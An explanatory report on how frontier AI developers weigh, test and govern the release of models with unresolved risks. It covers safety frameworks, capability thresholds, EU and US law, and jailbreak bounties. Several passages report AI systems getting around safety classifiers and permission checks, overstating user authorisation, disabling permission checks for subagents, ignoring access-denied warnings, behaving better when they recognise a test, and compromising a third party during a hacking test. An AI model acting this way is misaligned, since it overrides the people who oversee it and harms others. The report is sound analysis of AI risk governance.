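# How frontier AI developers decide to release models with unresolved safety problems

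## What it means to release a model with known risks

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

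The rating was a first for OpenAI, but frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI regularly release models with known problems. Alongside these models, they publish an account of the harm the models could do, the limits of their safeguards and the ways they misbehaved in tests. Release here means making a model available outside the company, to selected partners or to everyone. Someone inside the company has to decide that the model can be released with those problems unsolved, and customers, officials and outside researchers then have to judge whether that decision was sound.

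### Why some risk always remains

No developer can eliminate the risk of a release. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools a customer connects to it and the software other companies build around it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Many abilities also have both legitimate and harmful uses. If a model can find flaws in a browser, engineers can use it to patch them and thieves can use it to exploit them. A developer that removed this ability to stop the thieves would also take it from the engineers.

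Developers therefore rely on safeguards, meaning any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitoring, and limiting access. People keep getting past these safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. Ziosi and colleagues report that one public competition gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can tighten its filters, but tighter filters also block biology students and security engineers doing ordinary work.

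The decision to release a model depends on how much risk remains, how well the developer understands it and who will bear it. Safety engineers judge the amount of risk with a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, some risks are intolerable, others are small enough to accept, and people must reduce everything in between as far as they reasonably can. Knowledge of the risk can shift quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra; by September 1 it had concluded that the model had them. The people who bear the risk may have had no part in the decision. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, which came before Astra's release and did not involve Astra, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems.

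### Three kinds of known problem

"Known risk" covers several states of knowledge, all of which appear in one release. In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The examples below come mostly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two.

A developer may release a model knowing that it has a dangerous capability and that the safeguards against misuse are imperfect. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Removing such knowledge after training is hard. Ziosi and colleagues describe "unlearning" methods that suppress a harmful ability in most situations,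 but a determined user can bring it back with further training or a clever prompt. Anthropic left the ability in place and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. How well these safeguards work depends on how hard people try to get past them.

A developer may also release a model after seeing it misbehave and failing to train the behaviour out. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents (helper programs that take on part of a task) with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic interpreted them as attempts to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion completions would still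 include 100,000 cases. Some faults are far more frequent, at least in testing. In an exercise that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as mostly low-stakes, Astra looked for a way around warnings such as "access denied" in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models without the outer safeguards that might have stopped them.

Finally, the unresolved problem may lie in the tests themselves. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its harmful manipulation thresholds. But the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were clustered near the top and no longer distinguished between models. It also measured success against simulated people. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive and released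 the model.

Some models recognise when they are being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and may behave better in tests than elsewhere. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, a low rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its 2026 models, voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the model's system card to explain that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

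Each kind of problem calls for different work. More training may reduce a misbehaviour, while a dangerous capability needs safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, and a gap in the tests needs a better test or a wider margin for error. The problems can also combine. For Astra, OpenAI prepared for two routes to severe harm, a malicious user and a model acting without authorisation. The second worries the company only because the model is so capable. A habit of ignoring access warnings becomes a security threat, rather than a nuisance, when a model can break into hardened systems.

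### Residual, absolute and marginal risk

The terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" recur in these decisions. Safety engineers call the risk a model would pose with no safeguards its inherent risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. Suppose a model with no safeguards would lead to ten serious break-ins a year, and refusal training, classifiers and account bans prevent nine of them. The inherent risk is ten break-ins a year, and the residual risk is one.

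If rival companies already offer models with the same skill and equally imperfect safeguards, the person behind the remaining break-in could have used one of those, so the new release changes little. Its marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose, is close to zero. Absolute risk, in this debate, means the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. That risk is no lower, because the break-in still happens even though each company can truthfully say that its own model made no difference.

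The same evidence can therefore support opposite decisions. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's August 2026 assessment of its models gives both the absolute and the marginal figure, which the blogger thezvi welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

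Measuring marginal risk also requires a baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Responsible Scaling*, an early critique from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out that one of Anthropic's tentative thresholds required only that the risk of AI misuse be roughly equal to the risk of misuse without AI. A moving baseline is more troubling, because if each model only has to be about as safe as the last one or a rival's, total risk can rise for years without any single release looking like the cause.

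### From training to release

The paperwork for a release starts before the model exists, with the developer's safety framework. This is a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's Critical level, at which the developer must introduce stronger safeguards or analysis.

During training, developers test successive snapshots of the model. Anthropic's tests include a "helpful-only" version, which shows what the model can do without safeguards. Internal deployment usually follows, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. OpenAI says it required Astra-based models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then restricted that use for an initial period before making the models more widely available to staff as coding agents. Internal deployment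 provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, such as Anthropic's figures on evaded permission checks, but it also creates risk because the most advanced systems often run inside the company first. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal deployment than about how they approve releases.

Standard risk management then calls for the developer to compare its findings with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it releases the model only once the risk is acceptable. With the release, it publishes a system card (which some developers call a model card) that reports tests of the model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. The developer may amend the card later, as OpenAI did with Astra's on three dates in September 2026 alone.

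A risk report assesses the combined risk from all of a developer's models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic explains in its reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company issues these reports every three to six months, so a report may not coincide with a release. The August 2026 report covered events up to mid-July. Anthropic referred back to that report in the September card for Mythos 5.1, when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's tendency to act against what people intend) as "low rather than very low".

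A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which introduced it formally in 1965. Engineers in nuclear and other hazardous industries build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on safety cases for AI starts too late, by asking whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

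### Origins of the practice

The modern argument about releases began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters that now looks harmless. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version less than a tenth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the complete model in November, after OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release allowed time for study, but GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not take back the parameters once people had downloaded them. With GPT-3, in 2020, the company kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it, which let it watch how people used the model, cut off abusers and add safeguards later. This led to the idea of iterative deployment, which holds that developers should release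 increasingly capable systems in steps. The reasoning is that real use exposes problems that laboratories miss and gives society time to adjust, which works as long as the early mistakes are small enough to recover from.

Developers needed a pre-release rule for abilities where one mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. All three were voluntary, and the developers could rewrite them. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, citing what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's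 benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who accepts the risk

Medicines and aircraft also reach the public with known risks. A drug company cannot ordinarily sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved it for a stated use. The agency can approve a drug with serious side effects if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs them, and the label warns doctors about the remaining risks. Under Federal Aviation Administration standards, aircraft failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In both industries, the manufacturer gathers the evidence and argues that the product is safe enough, and an outside authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

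For the most part, an AI developer itself writes the framework, chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. Governments have some influence. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under an arrangement that can give officials up to 30 days with a model. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the White House does not plan to publish its framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In June 2026, officials went further and used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security, Fortune (2026) reported.

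The comparison has limits because an airliner has one purpose and regulators have decades of accident records, whereas nobody can yet put a defensible probability on most of the catastrophes that AI developers worry about. AI thresholds are therefore based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. A regulator who first saw an AI model in the last month before its release would have little of that history to examine. Even so, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

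## What company rules and the law require before release

Before a release, a developer that follows its own safety framework decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The companies differ more on how much risk is acceptable after safeguards. Each sets its own standard, and the law mostly requires them to write that standard down and follow it.

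### Which abilities trigger the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

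Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The fourth covers automated research. Hacking has no threshold of its own, although OpenAI gave Astra its top rating for that ability.

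Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, counts five critical levels and two tracked ones, and reports that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on September 23. Google also sets alert thresholds just below the critical levels so that it can respond before a model reaches one between rounds of testing.

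Thresholds with similar names can differ widely. For automated AI research, one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of it. A company whose models had tripled its pace of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI threshold. Google's research thresholds include a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost.

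OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use fixed baselines to judge how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines keep a threshold from rising just because every company's models have improved. Developers can still consider competitors' models later, when they decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

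### What counts as safe enough

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for "sufficiently". A model rated High must meet this standard before release, and one rated Critical must also meet it during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Staff record the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the report, the model's abilities, and the risk other companies' models already pose. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the panel's task as advising whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The panel can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

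The framework's written rules are stricter for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as planned. The company then set out the safeguards it required of a Critical model in a post two days before Astra's release.

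Anthropic's policy has no equivalent pass mark, only the company's own plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the industry. For models that could help a novice make a known weapon, the company plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, including rewards for people who report jailbreaks and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. The matching recommendation is that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. For fully automated research, the recommendation also covers attackers backed by a leading state and the company's own staff, including the chief executive.

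Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026 and removed an earlier commitment to pause. Since then, its firmest obligations have been to explain itself. Each risk report must state the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, say whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks too. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has given its reasons much more easily than they can judge whether those reasons are good enough.

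Google's standard is an "acceptable level" of residual risk. If a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google treats its risk as acceptable without further argument. If a model has reached a critical level, Google must support its assessment with a safety case. The company may consider how well the safeguards work, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and how widely it plans to release the model. It may also consider other public models, reasoning that if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

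A model can be acceptable to release to a few customers but not to the public, because acceptability depends partly on the size of the release. Google at first withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the model against the critical and the tracked levels for weapons. Google may skip the usual capability assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

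Meta's test depends more directly on what else is available. In the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If so, Meta rates the risk critical and stops development. If the model would give significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta rates the risk high and holds back the release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

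xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 permits release if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. To guard against loss of control, it requires the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when a user puts them under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but the second allows a model that lies in 49% of cases. A precise threshold can still be a lenient one.

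| Developer and edition | Risks covered | Release test | Must it state residual risk? | May it weigh benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, in an internal Safeguards Report | Not part of the stated test |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No fixed pass mark; the company explains why it accepts the risk | Yes, in a public risk report, with redactions | Yes, and it must explain the result |
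| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | Yes, in an assessment for internal review | Yes, when it considers publishing a model's weights; more loosely elsewhere |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological | Risk no higher than moderate after safeguards | It forms part of the internal rating | Yes, in general terms |
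| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Test scores within numerical limits | Only as test scores | Not part of the numerical limits |

### One model under five tests

Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much these differences can matter. Anthropic found that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but probably could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Each framework applies only to its own company's models, so what follows is hypothetical.

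Anthropic's first finding matches OpenAI's definition of High almost word for word, so OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards against misuse worked before it released the model. The second finding is harder to match to an OpenAI category. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, while OpenAI's test is whether the model can enable an expert to succeed. A model that cannot replace the specialist, but helps one over an obstacle that would otherwise have defeated the project, is below Anthropic's threshold. It could still be Critical under OpenAI's policy, and the company would then have to stop developing it until it had specified adequate safeguards.

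Google's requirements would depend first on the scale of the expected harm. If the attack were significant but not severe, the model would be at the tracked level, where Google does not require a safety case. If the harm could be severe, Google would need a safety case, but it could also point out that rival models offer the same help behind weaker filters. Those rivals would also make a critical rating hard to reach at Meta, because a model that duplicates their help does not *uniquely* enable an attack. Meta could still rate the risk high and withhold the model.

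xAI could release the model if its filters kept the answer rate below one in 20, however useful the remaining answers were. At a rate just under the limit, a person who sent 60 restricted queries could expect about three answers. Whether three answers matter depends on what they contain, and the rate does not measure that.

The same evidence could therefore lead one company to stop development and another to release the model. Two developers that both say they met their frameworks may not have met the same safety standard, so anyone comparing their claims needs to know what each framework required.

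### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. Providers can show that they meet the requirement by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance some other way.

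Under the safety chapter, a developer sets criteria in advance for which risks it will accept. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and they must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then explain in writing to the European Commission's AI Office why it is proceeding, how it reached the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold.

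Developers still choose the level of acceptable risk, but these duties have changed what they put in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The new document's approach to manipulation is still exploratory and lacks the three risk tiers OpenAI uses elsewhere. For this risk, OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

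The legal document also sets a much lower bar for serious harm. It covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its release rule is blunter too. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough, though what level is acceptable remains a matter of judgement.

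California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results in deciding whether to deploy. The developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a maximum level of risk.

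SB 53 lets the state of California enforce a company's voluntary safety promises, but the company chooses which document contains them. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law and its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If either company broke a rule that appeared only in its better-known policy, a California prosecutor might have to rely on the law's ban on misleading statements. The compliance document is therefore the place to start when checking what a developer can be fined for.

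New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as SB 53. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original bill would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53 removed that ban. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

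### Whether an authority can stop a release

None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. In the EU, the company decides for itself and sends in its reasons. The Commission can then evaluate the model and ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access, or withdraw the model from the market, but usually only after people have started using it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission these enforcement powers from August 2, 2026.

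California cannot block a release under SB 53. Its attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a developer fails to publish its framework or does not follow it. A developer that follows a weak framework has not broken that rule. New York's law, as amended, also gives the state no power to block a release, but it will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

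American officials can also intervene in other ways. In June 2026 they forced two Anthropic models off the market using export controls, which Congress did not design as a test of AI safety. For a company about to release a model in the United States, the law mainly requires that it publish its rules and follow them. For now, the company itself decides whether those rules are strict enough.

### How the frameworks score

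Researchers have tried to judge that strictness from outside. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading frameworks from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. The grades rely on expert judgement, and the paper suggests assigning them through surveys, structured expert discussions and audits.

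*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025), published by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so the companies could have made large improvements by adopting one another's practices. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

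In July 2025, SaferAI rated the largest developers, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's version 3.1, so they are a poor guide to the current ranking. They also measure documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well for a detailed procedure that it later ignored, or lose points for careful work that it never described. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, because the criteria come from industries with decades of accident data.

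Newer editions have fixed some weaknesses and left others. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security in Google's latest edition. But it finds the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Whether developers could set firmer limits

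That objection applies to the whole group. A developer can satisfy "sufficiently minimize", "acceptable level" or "strong argument" by deciding that it has done so, and the people who decide work for a company that wants to release the model. The developers do not really dispute how much they rely on judgement. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as balancing safety with innovation. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

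Developers can also change a threshold, or the safeguards it requires, as their models approach it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of protections, ASL-3, so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated those protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to it. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company relaxed a requirement because its analysis improved or because it would soon have to meet that requirement.

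In May 2026 Anthropic also redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and six weeks later, in July, its threshold for automated research. It decided that AI tools would not cross the automated research threshold if they greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives some reason to expect more of the same. It added that the concept had been hard to turn into a workable test.

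Developers argue that precise limits would be wrong more often than useful. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, measured in computing power, and for testers to spend 1% of the training compute on drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also said that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. Google also does not specify some safeguards until a model reaches the relevant threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will require.

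OpenAI makes a similar point about safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calling them an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

This defence is convincing for safeguards but less so for risk tolerance. A developer cannot know which classifier will stop the jailbreaks of two years from now, so a rule that named one would soon be obsolete. But a company could state the maximum annual risk of a mass-casualty attack that it would accept from its models without knowing which safeguards would keep the risk below that limit. Aviation regulators similarly set a maximum failure rate and leave the design to the manufacturer.

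The harder problem is that a company would have to estimate that chance using much the same judgement that critics object to in the word "acceptable". A numerical limit would still force the company to show its assumptions, and would make it harder to accept more risk in each new model without saying so. When a company can't give even a rough number, the European requirement to name the conditions that would undermine its decision offers a more modest check. For example, if a developer writes that its case depends on no one finding a jailbreak that works across most dangerous questions, and someone finds one, regulators can hold the developer to that statement.

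## Measuring the risk that remains after safeguards

To tell whether a model meets its safety standard, a developer has to estimate the model's residual risk. Developers use several kinds of tests for this, which cover what the model can do with its safeguards removed, how hard those safeguards are to get past, and how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The results range from exam scores to counts of jailbreaks and can't be added up, so staff combine them by judgement. The resulting estimate may be no more exact than a phrase. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

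### Dangerous capability

The most direct test of a dangerous ability is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the internet group's plans at 25% and the Claude group's at 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for its stronger ASL-3 protections was 2.8 times.

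The model was below the threshold, but not by a safe margin. The 63% score had an error of 13 points either way, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold of 2.8. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections and applied them to Opus 4. It has required them ever since for models with similar or greater general abilities.

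Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger protections, and relies largely on automated tests for other models. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test with images, compared with 22% for human experts. On a long exercise in obtaining a pathogen, it scored 0.91 with five attempts, above the threshold of 0.8.

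Anthropic says it is hard to estimate from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work. The company does not know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts also disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and cannot easily learn from text. Testers cannot ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks that need similar skills.

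The test results were clearer for more advanced weapons work. Experts with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would count as evidence against the model having the dangerous ability. It still called its overall rating for new weapons substantially uncertain, because it had not yet determined in detail what kind of AI help would matter most.

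Hacking is easier to test realistically, since testers can build a network and let the model attack it. Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated networks lacked many of the defences a real company might have, so success there may overstate the danger. The testers also capped the amount of text the model could process, and its performance was still improving when it reached the cap, so a better-funded attacker might get more from the model than the test showed.

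### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its stronger models from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons. Attempts to make such weapons are too rare for the company to count how many the classifiers prevent. Instead, it measures how hard it is for skilled people to bypass the classifiers and how often a working bypass method becomes widely available.

The main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a dangerous subject, especially if the model's answers stay accurate and detailed. Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to take months, and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over several weeks. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model noticeably less competent, would be much less useful to such a person. This reasoning would be weaker if a single session could provide a workable plan, and Anthropic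 admits that it isn't confident about this.

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers in search of universal jailbreaks. Approved participants in its bug bounty try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and software grades the answers. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000, and partial successes earn less. On average, more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Anthropic also uses other outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and hires contractors to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

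By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced the upgraded classifiers in May 2025. This was better than it had predicted. An earlier analysis had allowed for highly effective jailbreaks being public on one day in every five to ten. Bounty participants and red-teamers did find jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the repairs took longer than it had hoped. In limited testing, most of these jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse.

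This is good evidence that a casual attacker would struggle, but weaker evidence that a determined one would. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "publicly known" if an ordinary internet search would find it, and acknowledges that its contractors may have found nothing on private forums because they could not get into the right ones. Someone who can sell a method for more than $45,000 has little reason to report it. Anthropic had also cut back on offline monitoring, a slower check of past conversations that could reveal jailbreaks in actual use, because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

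The classifiers also do not cover every account. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. The US government version of Claude also runs without the classifiers, on secure networks for people with security clearances. Anthropic relies on vetting for these users, and the bug bounty provides no evidence about how well the vetting works.

Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview reported that attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, with no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. This improvement is mostly in the model's own tendency to refuse, so it does not show that the classifiers had become harder to bypass. Anthropic kept its risk rating for known weapons unchanged from February.

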